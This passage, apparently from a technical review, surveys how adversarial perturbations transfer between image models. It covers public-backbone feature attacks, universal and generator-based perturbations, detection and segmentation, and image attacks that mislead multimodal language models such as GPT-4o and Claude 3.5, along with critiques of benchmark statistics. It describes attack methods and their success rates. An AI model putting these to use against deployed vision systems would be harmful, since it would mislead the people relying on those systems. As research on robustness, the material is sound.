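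Full fine-tuning does not always change the backbone much, however. Following a PyTorch tutorial, the team trained a ResNet-18 to tell ants from bees. Targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the last layer was trained and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. According to the team, the rates were close because 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate barely moved the weights. With only two classes, any mistake is also the targeted one, so the fair comparison is with the 37.25% untargeted rate for flowers rather than the 1.1% targeted rate.

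The attacker also has to choose the right layer to imitate. For faces, targeted attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time from layer 13 upwards but at most 1.2% of the time from layer 10 or below. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can sometimes identify it with a few queries, by making an image for which a candidate backbone's features are all zero. If the candidate is right, the target's scores depend only on the constants in its last layer, so they come out unusually even. This method identified the backbone of all seven models tested, but it works only if the developer retrained only the last layer.

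By contrast, Carlini–Wagner attacks on the backbone's original labels fooled the fine-tuned models less than 0.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the changed final layer, but the choice of attack may be part of the reason, since Carlini–Wagner images can transfer badly even between ordinary classifiers.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that needs no example image. Rezaei and Liu retrained the last layer of VGG-Face to recognise five to 20 people. The attack alters an image until one of the 4,096 numbers in its feature vector is very large and the rest are zero or below. The last layer scores each person by a weighted sum of the features, so the person with the largest weight on that feature gets by far the highest score. With equal numbers of training photographs per person, the model identified 87.8% of the altered images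 as one of the people with at least 99% confidence when there were five people, and 79.2% when there were 20. In the five-person test, it did the same for 12.6% of random photographs of strangers.

These rates differ from the usual transfer rates because the attack isn't limited to small changes and often starts from a blank image. It also depends on feature values that real photographs never produce. The largest value in a normal face's vector averaged about 24, while the attack aimed for 1,000. When Rezaei and Liu aimed for 50, almost no images worked, so a check for extreme values would stop this attack. Adding two more new layers at the end lowered success only from 87.8% to 85.7%.

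### Full fine-tuning and adapters

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation before the target exists. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) used only a pretrained backbone and ImageNet photographs to make each universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. They made one for each backbone and tested it on models fine-tuned on ten other datasets, using images from those datasets. The l-infinity budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack makes the outputs of the first layers as large as possible because early layers change least during fine-tuning.

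The best version caused average error rates of 72.2% on a ResNet-101, 77.8% on a ResNet-50 and 95.3% on a ViT-B. These figures include the images the models misclassified without an attack, which averaged 12–14%. Assuming those images stayed misclassified, the pattern fooled the models on about 68%, 74% and 95% of the rest. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 barely raised the error. The averages are safer to use than the rates for single datasets, because the published tables list some of the same ResNet-50 results under different dataset names.

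Ban and Dong call the ViT's vulnerability severe and link it to the transformer design, but later results point to its pretraining. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the same universal attack on ViT-B backbones trained in three ways. AugReg learns from labelled images, while MAE and DINO are self-supervised and use no labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, and DINO learns to give matching features to different views of the same image.

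The team also introduced a stronger attack, DTA, which makes a separate perturbation for each image. It lowers the average cosine similarity between each patch's feature vectors before and after the change, starting with the first layer. If the similarity stays above 0.25, DTA attacks the later two-thirds of the network together, picks the four layers with the lowest similarity, and attacks those again. The next table gives average error rates over ten datasets, with a budget of 10/255 for every attack. LoRA and AdaptFormer are two kinds of adapter.

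| Attack | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | AugReg | 34.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Universal | MAE | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Universal | DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| DTA | AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| DTA | MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DTA | DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |

Under the universal attack, a transformer fine-tuned from MAE is wrong 95% of the time, while the same architecture fine-tuned from DINO is wrong 23%, so the architecture itself is not the cause. The attack targets early layers, which are the weakest in MAE. The weakest layers are in the middle of DINO and at the end of AugReg. DTA looks for the weak layers and does well on all three backbones. A low error rate under one feature attack may therefore mean only that the attack disturbed the wrong layers.

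Adapters leave models more exposed than full fine-tuning does, but the difference depends on the attack. Averaged over the three backbones, the universal attack's error rate is 12 to 16 percentage points lower after full fine-tuning than with adapters, while DTA's is two points lower. Nearly all of DTA's difference comes from DINO models on two datasets. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, DTA caused 37.1% errors after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 74.8%, 90.3% and 90.9%. On each of the other eight datasets, the three methods were within four points of one another. House numbers don't look much like ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have had to change the backbone more for SVHN.

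The highest possible rate also varies with the number of classes. A classifier that gives every image the same label is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes and 99% on a hundred. For MAE with LoRA, DTA caused 90.5% errors on CIFAR-10, 97.3% on a dataset of 37 pet breeds and 99.0% on one of 101 dishes, almost exactly the rates for a classifier that always gives the same label. The CIFAR-10 model was therefore no more robust than the other two, despite its lower error rate.

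### Medical models with and without pretraining

In all these tests the attacker uses the target's own backbone. Bortsova and colleagues studied an attacker who knows only that the target was probably pretrained on ImageNet, and who trains a complete source model for the same medical task. They used the same three kinds of image as in their tests on different patients, but trained the source and target on the same patients, from different starting weights. As before, the table shows how far the attacks lowered the target's AUC.

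| Source → target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | | | |
| ImageNet → ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Random → random | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet → random | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Random → ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| **Different architectures** | | | |
| ImageNet → ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Random → random | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet → random | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
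| Random → ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

On retinal images, pretraining both models more than doubled the damage from transferred attacks. When the pretrained models also shared an architecture, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, so it ranked practically every diseased eye as healthier than every healthy one. An Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121 have no weights in common, yet attacks between them lowered the AUC by 0.70 when both were pretrained and by 0.31 when neither was. Learning from the same public images evidently makes networks more alike even when their architectures differ.

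Pretraining had the opposite effect for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the change in transfer tracked how much pretraining helped on clean images. Pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.08 for the retina and 0.03 for X-rays, and didn't raise it for tissue. The changes in transfer follow the same order, but three datasets are few to base a rule on, and one of the team's own results doesn't fit the pattern. When the targets had only a tenth of the training data, pretraining slightly lowered their clean AUC for tissue but still increased transfer.

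In all three fields, when the models shared an architecture, attacks between a pretrained and a randomly initialised model did less damage than attacks between two randomly initialised ones. A developer could therefore gain some protection by starting from random or private weights. For retinal images, that would lower clean AUC by 0.08.

### DINO, CLIP and other encoders

Arakelyan and colleagues ran the widest test of fine-tuned models, using 21 self-supervised backbones. They trained 352 classifiers from these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a flower dataset and a pet dataset. For some classifiers they trained only new final layers, and for others they fine-tuned the whole network. They made about 20,000 comparisons between source and target classifiers that shared a backbone.

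Attack success fell more when the attacker didn't know whether the target's backbone was frozen or fully fine-tuned than when the attacker didn't know the target's dataset. Not knowing the number of new final layers mattered least. When the target's backbone was frozen, adversarial images made on other classifiers with the same backbone came close to white-box success. They were much less effective when the target was fully fine-tuned. Attacking the backbone directly, without any final layers, worked against both kinds of target and was more effective than almost all of the other attacks.

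Averaged over the comparisons, one small transformer pretrained with DINO misclassified 63.4% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on CIFAR-100, and another misclassified 49.5% and 64.8%. Three ResNets had rates similar to the second transformer's. They were pretrained with SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same photograph, or with a related method. These error rates cover whole test sets, including images the model would misclassify without an attack, so a backbone poorly suited to the task will look vulnerable. Networks pretrained to colour greyscale photographs had the highest rates, 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100, but this older method may simply give poor features.

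Two of the paper's conclusions need qualifying. The paper reports that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack, but the black-box attack had only ten queries per image, and such methods normally need at least a thousand. The paper also concludes that having the backbone's weights is worth as much as knowing everything else about the target's training. However, the source models in that comparison also came from the same backbone, so the result shows only that repeating the target's fine-tuning adds little once the attacker has the backbone.

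How a network was pretrained can matter more than its architecture. Under Ban and Dong's attack, models fine-tuned from a ResNet-50 had an average error rate of 59.7% when it was pretrained with MoCo and 77.8% when it was pretrained with SimCLR, a similar method. Models fine-tuned from CLIP had an average error rate of 93.6%, but their clean accuracy isn't known, so part of the difference may come from errors they would make without the attack.

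Attacks seem to transfer less well when CLIP-type models do not share an encoder. As the tests on adversarially trained sources showed, targeted images made on a standard ResNet-50 almost never worked on CLIP. *VEAttack*, a 2025 paper, measures image–text retrieval, in which a model finds the caption that fits a picture or the reverse. In the caption-finding task, three attacks made on a CLIP model with a transformer encoder succeeded 44–65% of the time on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, but only 17–28% of the time on ALBEF, a separately developed model. Making the images on a more robust CLIP encoder raised the weakest attack's success on ALBEF from 16.6% to 35.4%. Errors are counted differently in retrieval and classification, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for fine-tuned classifiers.

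High untargeted error rates don't measure how often a targeted attack would succeed, especially if the damaged features lead the model to give every image the same label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes a targeted attack meant to work on any model built on a public encoder.

### Changing the weights on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning may leave a model too similar to its backbone, but a developer can train it to differ more. Wang and colleagues retrained their face model with a penalty for features similar to the backbone's. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, but that of untargeted attacks fell only from 100% to 91.5%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by about three percentage points.

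Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the new model on altered images, lowers untargeted rates much more. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their three backbones on CIFAR-10 using DTA images with a budget of 4/255, then tested them with DTA at 10/255. The error rate fell from 91.9% to 12.3% for AugReg, from 89.9% to 5.5% for MAE and from 74.8% to 11.9% for DINO. Most of the remaining errors were ones the models also made on clean images. But the test used the same attack as the training. Training on universal perturbations instead gave little protection against DTA for two of the three backbones, with error rates of about 75%. Those two models were also seven to nine points more accurate on clean images than their DTA-trained counterparts.

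Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial pretraining by the backbone's maker protects fine-tuned models. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been adversarially pretrained with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Error rates stayed below 30% under all their attacks after full fine-tuning, and below 45% with LoRA. In Ban and Dong's tests on a ResNet-50, adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average error only from 77.8% to 68.9%, while adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary backbone lowered it to 30.0%. The studies differed in architecture, pretraining method and attacks, so they don't show which of these determines whether a backbone's robustness survives fine-tuning.

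## Do perturbations transfer across image domains and tasks?

Perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier can disrupt networks that classify other kinds of images or perform other tasks. The damage ranges from little more than random noise would cause to near-total failure. The source and target networks in these tests often have less in common than a fine-tuned model and its public backbone, though many of the targets still have some link to ImageNet.

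When the domain changes, the source and target are both classifiers, but they were trained on different images with different classes. For example, an attacker might use an ImageNet network to target a classifier of bird species. When the task changes, the target does something other than classify images, such as drawing boxes around objects, labelling every pixel or describing the picture in words.

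Source and target labels don't match across domains or tasks, so researchers look only at the target's output. For classifiers, they report the drop in accuracy or the fooling rate, which here means the share of images whose predicted label changes. For object detectors, the usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the detector finds most objects with few false boxes. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. For segmentation models, which label every pixel, the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

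Random noise also lowers all these scores, so a study needs a noise control to show how much of the drop comes from the attack.

### How a generator makes perturbations

Many cross-domain attacks use a generator, a network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The attacker trains it against a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The generator alters each training image, and the result is clipped to stay within the budget and passed to the classifier. The gradient of the attack's loss then updates the generator's weights. Over many images, the generator learns a general way of adding harmful patterns, so the attacker can apply it to any image, including kinds absent from its training data, without calculating another gradient.

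CDA, the generative attack whose transfer rate rose steeply with the budget in tests by Zhao and colleagues, works this way. Naseer, Khan and colleagues introduced it in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Their generator learns to widen the gap between the classifier's scores for the clean and altered images. This raised the fooling rate by seven to nine percentage points compared with an ordinary classification loss. The method needs no labels, because the classifier's prediction on the clean image can replace them.

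### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

In their hardest test, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, rather than against an ImageNet classifier. They then used the generators to alter ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The table gives the fooling rates at perturbation budgets of 10/255 and 16/255.

| Generator's training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
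|---|---|---|---|
| No generator (Gaussian noise) | 23.6% → 33.8% | 18.1% → 25.8% | 17.1% → 23.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% → 62.1% | 22.0% → 34.5% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| Paintings | 47.1% → 66.5% | 31.5% → 47.5% | 29.0% → 44.5% |
| Comics | 48.5% → 67.8% | 33.7% → 51.8% | 31.8% → 50.4% |

At the smaller perturbation limit, the X-ray generator beat Gaussian noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than four on the other two networks. Even that small lead may be partly due to larger pixel changes, since Gaussian noise kept within a limit usually changes many pixels by much less than the limit allows, while a generator can change most of them by the full amount.

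Paintings and comics worked better than X-rays, even though ChexNet classifies only X-rays. Paintings and comics have more texture and colour, but there were also five to eight times as many of them. ChexNet also had some connection to ImageNet, because its developers started from ImageNet weights.

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99%, which come from an easier test where the generator learned from paintings or comics but the fixed classifier was an ImageNet network. With paintings and a budget of 10/255, the generator fooled VGG-19 in 99.0% of cases when the fixed classifier was VGG-16, 85.9% when it was ResNet-152, and 47.1% when it was ChexNet. Training on ImageNet photographs instead of paintings raised the rate with VGG-16 by half a point and the rate with ResNet-152 by seven points, so the choice of fixed classifier mattered much more than the choice of training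 images.

Transfer also depended on the target classifier. The generator that fooled VGG-19 99.0% of the time fooled ResNet-152 only 47.9% of the time, so its success on VGG-19 depended partly on the similarity between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The paper's conclusion gives rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics. Those rates are for a perturbation budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's predictions and 47% of ResNet-50's.

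### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to other domains. Its method, BIA, trains a generator on ImageNet photographs against an ImageNet classifier. Like the attacks on public backbones, BIA targets features instead of the prediction. The generator learns to lower the cosine similarity between a middle layer's features for the clean image and for the altered one. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the last layer is too closely tied to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while middle layers detect patterns that other classifiers also use.

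They tested seven datasets with perturbations of up to 10/255. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers) have small images in broad classes. The other three require fine distinctions between 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 100 types of aircraft. The next table gives transfer rates estimated from the average accuracies before and after the attack, assuming that images the target already misclassified stayed misclassified. The source is always a DenseNet-169, and the first column covers six other ImageNet classifiers.

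| Attack | ImageNet | Birds, cars and aircraft | CIFAR, STL-10 and SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% | 7% | 10% |
| MI-FGSM with DI | 83% | 25% | 15% |
| CDA | 81% | 32% | 24% |
| BIA | 82% | 68% | 22% |

Three of the attacks transfer at nearly the same rate on ImageNet but at very different rates on images of birds, cars and aircraft.

Similarity between the images doesn't explain which datasets were easiest to attack. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, yet BIA lowered accuracy on them only from 77.6% to 69.8%. On the much smaller CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 39.0%. Bird, car and aircraft classifiers usually start from ImageNet weights, which may be why BIA worked so well on them. The CIFAR-100 classifier may simply be fragile, since PGD also lowered its accuracy by 20 points, compared with three for the STL-10 classifier. A noise control would help settle this,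 but the main results don't include one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two additions to BIA. The first randomly shifts and rescales the pixel values during training, because datasets differ in brightness and contrast. ImageNet's pixel values, for example, vary about twice as much as SVHN's. With this addition, accuracy on SVHN fell to 81.5%, compared with 86.1% for plain BIA and 96.0% without an attack. The second averages the source's feature maps to find the important parts of the picture and concentrates the attack there. It lowered average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 29.2% to 20.8%, but didn't help on the four datasets with broad classes.

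The best source also depended on the domain. With plain BIA, the DenseNet-169 generator reduced the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 29.2%, compared with 51.1% for the VGG-16 generator. On the other four datasets, the VGG-16 generator did better, reducing accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 66.7% for the DenseNet-169 generator.

### Generators compared with per-image attacks

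A generator is much faster to use than an attack that optimises each image separately, but its images usually transfer less well. Li and colleagues compared seven generative methods with their combined attack in TA-Bench, using a ResNet-152 as the source and a budget of 8/255. The source and all ten targets classify ImageNet photographs, so the comparison measures transfer between architectures, not domains. The rates below are averages for each group of targets.

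| Attack | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3 | EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt | Four transformers | All ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, per image | 93% | 69% | 54% | 69% |
| GAPF | 91% | 47% | 19% | 47% |
| BIA | 74% | 19% | 9% | 32% |
| CDA | 59% | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| BIA with random rescaling | 70% | 13% | 7% | 28% |
| BIA with feature averaging | 61% | 14% | 9% | 27% |
| TTP | 55% | 9% | 6% | 22% |
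| C-GSP | 44% | 8% | 9% | 20% |

On the three older convolutional networks, GAPF succeeds almost as often as the per-image attack, but on transformers it succeeds only about a third as often. The generators' rates also fall sharply on the two newer convolutional networks, so attention can't fully explain the decline. TTP and C-GSP may be at a disadvantage here because they are designed for targeted attacks. BIA's two additions, which helped in some other domains, lower its average on ImageNet.

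Ordinary classification errors don't inflate these rates, but the benchmark doesn't report a noise baseline. Where a generator fooled a transformer in only 4–10% of cases, noise might have done nearly as well.

Naseer and colleagues had rated generators much more highly. In their tests on 1,000 photographs, a generator trained on paintings against Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 99.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the best per-image attack. They allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, a limit that suits CDA particularly well, and their per-image attacks were weaker than TA-Bench's combination. All their ordinary targets in that test were convolutional.

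### Detection and segmentation

Standard classification attacks did only moderate damage to some object detectors in early tests, partly because of the attack settings. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) made adversarial images on three ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five detectors and two segmentation models. They ran the standard attacks with the settings of earlier papers, mostly 20 steps of 1/255, and again with 100 steps of 4/255. The budget was 16/255 throughout.

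Their own attack, dispersion reduction, lowers the standard deviation of the values in a middle layer's output:

minimise std( f_k(x′) ),  subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack lowers the contrast in the network's features, much like lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects in it disappear. It needs no labels. Lu and colleagues argue that it should work for any task, because later layers recognise things through large weighted sums of particular features, and flattening the features makes those sums smaller.

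They tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted each target's output on the clean photograph as correct, so a target scores 100 without an attack. The table gives average scores after attack, calculated from their full results. Lower scores mean more transfer.

| Attack | Detection, 20 steps | Detection, 100 steps | Segmentation, 20 steps | Segmentation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24.9 | 13.3 | 35.1 | 22.6 |
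| MI-FGSM with DI | 13.5 | 9.5 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | – | 7.4 | – | 16.9 |

The longer attacks with bigger steps did more damage in both tasks, possibly in part because they pushed more pixel values to the limit, which makes the total change to the image larger. The change in settings also explains some of dispersion reduction's apparent advantage. The paper reports that dispersion reduction lowers the detection score by 3.8 points more than the best alternative, but its averages for the alternatives include the 20-step runs. When every attack runs for 100 steps, the difference is about two points.

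The attacks harmed some detectors much more than others. After 20 steps of PGD on Inception v3, YOLOv3's score fell from 100 to 51.3, the highest score after an attack in this ImageNet test. After dispersion reduction on VGG-16, YOLOv3 scored 17.0 and Faster R-CNN scored 1.2. Faster R-CNN uses a ResNet-50 backbone, but images made on ResNet-152 harmed it no more than those made on VGG-16, so sharing a design with the source model doesn't explain its weakness.

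Lu and colleagues didn't test random noise, which is a serious gap because they score the detector against its own output on the clean photograph. If the detector finds a faint object in the clean photograph but misses it in the altered one, that counts as a loss, and any noise would cause some of these losses. The other domain tests also suggest caution about how general the attack is. When Zhang and colleagues ran dispersion reduction on a DenseNet-169 with a budget of 10/255, the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers fell only from 90.9% to 80.8%.

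To test text recognition, Lu and colleagues submitted 100 altered photographs to a commercial Google service, again treating its output on the clean images as correct. The service recognised 4.1% of the words after dispersion reduction on VGG-16 and 15.9% after MI-FGSM. Words in photographs are often small, so noise with the same limit could also make many of them unreadable, but Lu and colleagues did not measure this.

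### Captions and answers to questions

A model that describes an image has no fixed set of labels, so researchers must decide what makes a description wrong. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, asked three multimodal language models two questions about each of 100 ImageNet photographs. One was whether the image showed the true label, and a "no" counted as a successful attack. The other was what the main object in the image was, and Claude 3.5 judged whether the answer matched the true label or a synonym.

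All the adversarial images were made on a ResNet-50 with momentum, input augmentation and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The ranges below run from the least successful attack to the most successful. The least successful attack shuffles and slightly rotates blocks of the image at each step. The most successful combines several augmentations, including perspective changes that imitate a different camera position.

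| Model | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 80–91% | 69–81% |
| Claude 3.5 | 49–61% | 66–82% |
| GPT-4o | 38–57% | 51–75% |

These rates are similar to those for some image classifiers with a different architecture. For example, one version of the perspective attack caused wrong answers to the open question 75% of the time on average and fooled an ordinary ViT 64.5% of the time.

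The comparison has neither clean images nor random noise as a control, and the open-ended question probably produces many errors by itself. ImageNet's labels include individual dog breeds, and a photograph may contain several objects, so a model could give a sensible answer that doesn't match the label. The attacks must still have caused a good part of the errors, because GPT-4o's error rate varied by 24 percentage points between attacks on the same photographs. With only 100 photographs, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten points. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

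Other studies start from image–text retrieval, the task of matching pictures with captions. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) made universal perturbations on two retrieval models, CLIP and ALBEF, and tested them on BLIP, which writes captions, and on a version of ALBEF that finds the part of an image a phrase describes. All the attacks transferred much less well to these tasks. The paper attributes the drop to differences in data, architecture and purpose, but architecture can't explain it when ALBEF is both source and target.

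*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) also tests transfer from retrieval to captioning. It reports gains over an earlier attack of 2.5% to 6.5% on five measures of caption quality. Standard measures of this kind compare captions with human-written ones, so a lower score may mean that a caption is false, or only that it is vaguer or worded differently. The gains therefore don't show how often the captions were wrong.

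A stricter test is whether the description contains a particular object that the attacker chose. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) applies this test to adversarial patches, which visibly alter one area of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. The researchers designed the patches to fool classification, then reused the same images for other tasks without further optimisation. A caption counted only if it described the chosen object as part of the scene rather than as a printed motif. With the best method, 29.9% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41.1% of those for infrared images met this criterion. When the models answered questions about the objects in the picture, the figures were 23.4% and 47.3%.

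The study also includes random patches, which makes it better controlled than most work on captioning. In most settings, patches from the best method lowered caption quality and the share of correct answers more than any other patches tested. But several of the target models share an image encoder, so they are not independent tests of transfer.

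## How much do the choice of images, preprocessing and target models move the result?

For the same attack, changing the photographs can move the transfer rate between two networks from under 2% to almost 90%, and changing the targets can move the attack's average rate from 8% to 70%. Preprocessing had a smaller effect in the benchmark that tested it. Errors that a target makes without any attack can make weak and strong attacks look almost equally good.

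### Easy and hard photographs

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Utku Ozbulak and colleagues looked on ImageNet for the kind of variation between images that Katzir and Elovici found on smaller datasets. Their seven classifiers were AlexNet, SqueezeNet (a small convolutional network), VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and ViT-L, and they used the 19,025 validation photographs that all seven classified correctly. They limited perturbations to 38/255, more than twice the usual maximum. They tested the image on the other networks after every attack step and counted a transfer if any version fooled the network, which gives higher rates than testing only the final image.

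They ranked the photographs by

Q = (second-highest probability) / (highest probability)

taken from a network's prediction on the clean image. When Q is close to 1, the network barely prefers the right label. The table gives average PGD transfer rates for all the photographs, for the tenth with the lowest Q and for the tenth with the highest.

| Source → target | All | Lowest Q | Highest Q |
|---|---|---|---|
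| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |

The choice of photographs can change which target is fooled more often. Adversarial images made on ViT-L from high-Q photographs fooled AlexNet slightly more often than they fooled ViT-B. Those made from low-Q photographs fooled ViT-B more than half the time and AlexNet almost never.

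A stronger attack narrows the gap between low-Q and high-Q photographs. With MI-FGSM, the transfer rate from ViT-L to AlexNet was 80.6% on the low-Q photographs and 98.9% on the high-Q ones. Both rates are close to the maximum, so the choice of photographs can make less difference, but the gap also narrowed where MI-FGSM transferred less well. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its rates were 51.7% on the low-Q photographs and 83.5% on the high-Q ones.

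For some photographs, random noise or a change in overall brightness is enough to change a classifier's prediction. Ozbulak and colleagues tried both, within the same 38/255 limit and with several attempts per photograph, and changed the prediction of at least one of the seven networks for 9,615 photographs, about half the set. Adversarial images made from these photographs transferred far more often than the rest, so some of their transfers may have little to do with the source model.

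### How much is sampling error?

The paper's best-known figure is a different one. When the team drew 1,000 of the 19,025 photographs at random, 10,000 times over, the highest and lowest transfer rates for a pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Chance accounts for nearly all of that. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n photographs is about

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

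This margin is 3.1 points either way for a rate of 50% on 1,000 photographs. It falls to 1.9 points for a rate of 10%, and to 1.4 points for a rate of 50% on 5,000 photographs. Among 10,000 random draws of 1,000 photographs at a 50% rate, the highest and lowest results should lie almost four standard errors from the average, a range of about 12 points, even if every photograph were equally hard to attack. A study that draws 1,000 photographs at random will usually land within three points of the full set's rate, but one that selects them another way may be further off, as the table shows.

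Some published differences are smaller than the margin of error. The transferred error rates in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* come from 1,000 adversarial images, so its rates of 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM are effectively the same.

Comparing two attacks on the same photographs is more precise than their separate margins of error would imply, because only the photographs on which the attacks disagree affect the difference. If one attack alone succeeds on b of n photographs and the other alone on c, the margin on the difference between their rates is roughly 1.96 · √(b + c) / n. If b is 40, c is 10 and n is 1,000, the difference is three points with a margin of 1.4, so the first attack is better even if the two separate intervals overlap. A table of rates doesn't give b and c, so readers can't calculate this margin unless the paper also includes the result for each photograph.

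### Photographs that every model classifies correctly

Many studies keep only photographs that all their networks label correctly. This removes ordinary errors, but it also removes the photographs that are easiest to attack. When one network mislabels a photograph, the others often label it correctly by only a small margin, and photographs with small margins are the high-Q ones.

The bias grows with the number of models, because each new one can only remove photographs. In the study by Ozbulak and colleagues, 38% of the validation set remained after removing every photograph that any of the seven networks got wrong. The least accurate model removes the most photographs. Adding AlexNet to a study removes every photograph that AlexNet gets wrong, which changes the measured transfer rate between a ResNet and a DenseNet even though neither network has changed.

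Their results allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. PGD images made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-50 9.8% of the time on the quarter of photographs with the lowest Q, 25.9% on the middle half and 55.8% on the quarter with the highest Q. If an additional model removed exactly the top quarter, the overall rate would fall from 29.4% to about 20.5%. The photographs removed by a real model would not match that quarter exactly, so the fall would be smaller.

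Mahmood and colleagues instead chose the photographs separately for each pair of networks. The rate for a pair then doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, but different cells of the transfer matrix are based on different photographs. Li and colleagues used the same 5,000 photographs for every model and reported accuracy so that other researchers could add targets later without repeating the selection. But a new target may misclassify some of the clean photographs, and those errors then look like transfers.

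### Errors without an attack

Wang and colleagues count ordinary errors as successful attacks, which probably explains an odd column in their 2026 benchmark. The table shows results for an ordinary VGG-16, an adversarially trained model, and randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Among the attacks, MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when slightly altered, OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations, and DRA retrains the source model before attacking it.

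| Attack | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% | 26.2% |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 40.0% | 26.8% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 70.8% | 41.9% | 30.5% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 60.9% | 69.4% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 70.8% | 85.7% |

Taken at face value, the benchmark's figures mean that I-FGSM fools the adversarially trained model more often than the undefended VGG-16, which contradicts all the other evidence on such models. The adversarially trained model's rate is also nearly constant across attacks. It is never below 38.4%, and it is between 40% and 46% for most attacks, including some that fool VGG-16 more than 90% of the time.

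A high error rate on clean images would produce this pattern, although the evidence is indirect. Similar models misclassify many images without an attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a clean accuracy of 64.44% for one adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, and the eight adversarially trained targets in *Defense That Attacks* averaged 64.3%. Targeted attacks rarely get credit for an accidental error, and every one in the benchmark except OPS succeeded against the adversarially trained model at most 0.3% of the time. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence, because targeted images often fail on undefended models too.

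If e is the error rate under attack and c the clean error rate, and if misclassified photographs stay misclassified, the share of the remaining photographs that the attack fools is

(e − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 35.6%, as it is for the classifier with 64.44% accuracy. The correction then lowers I-FGSM's rate from 39.7% to 6.4%, MEF's from 47.6% to 18.7% and DRA's from 70.8% to 54.7%. MEF's rate is about a fifth higher than I-FGSM's before the correction and almost three times as high after it.

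The corrected rates for weak attacks depend heavily on c. If c were 38.4%, the highest value the column allows under the same assumption, I-FGSM's rate would be 2.1%. A row of results for the clean photographs would determine c.

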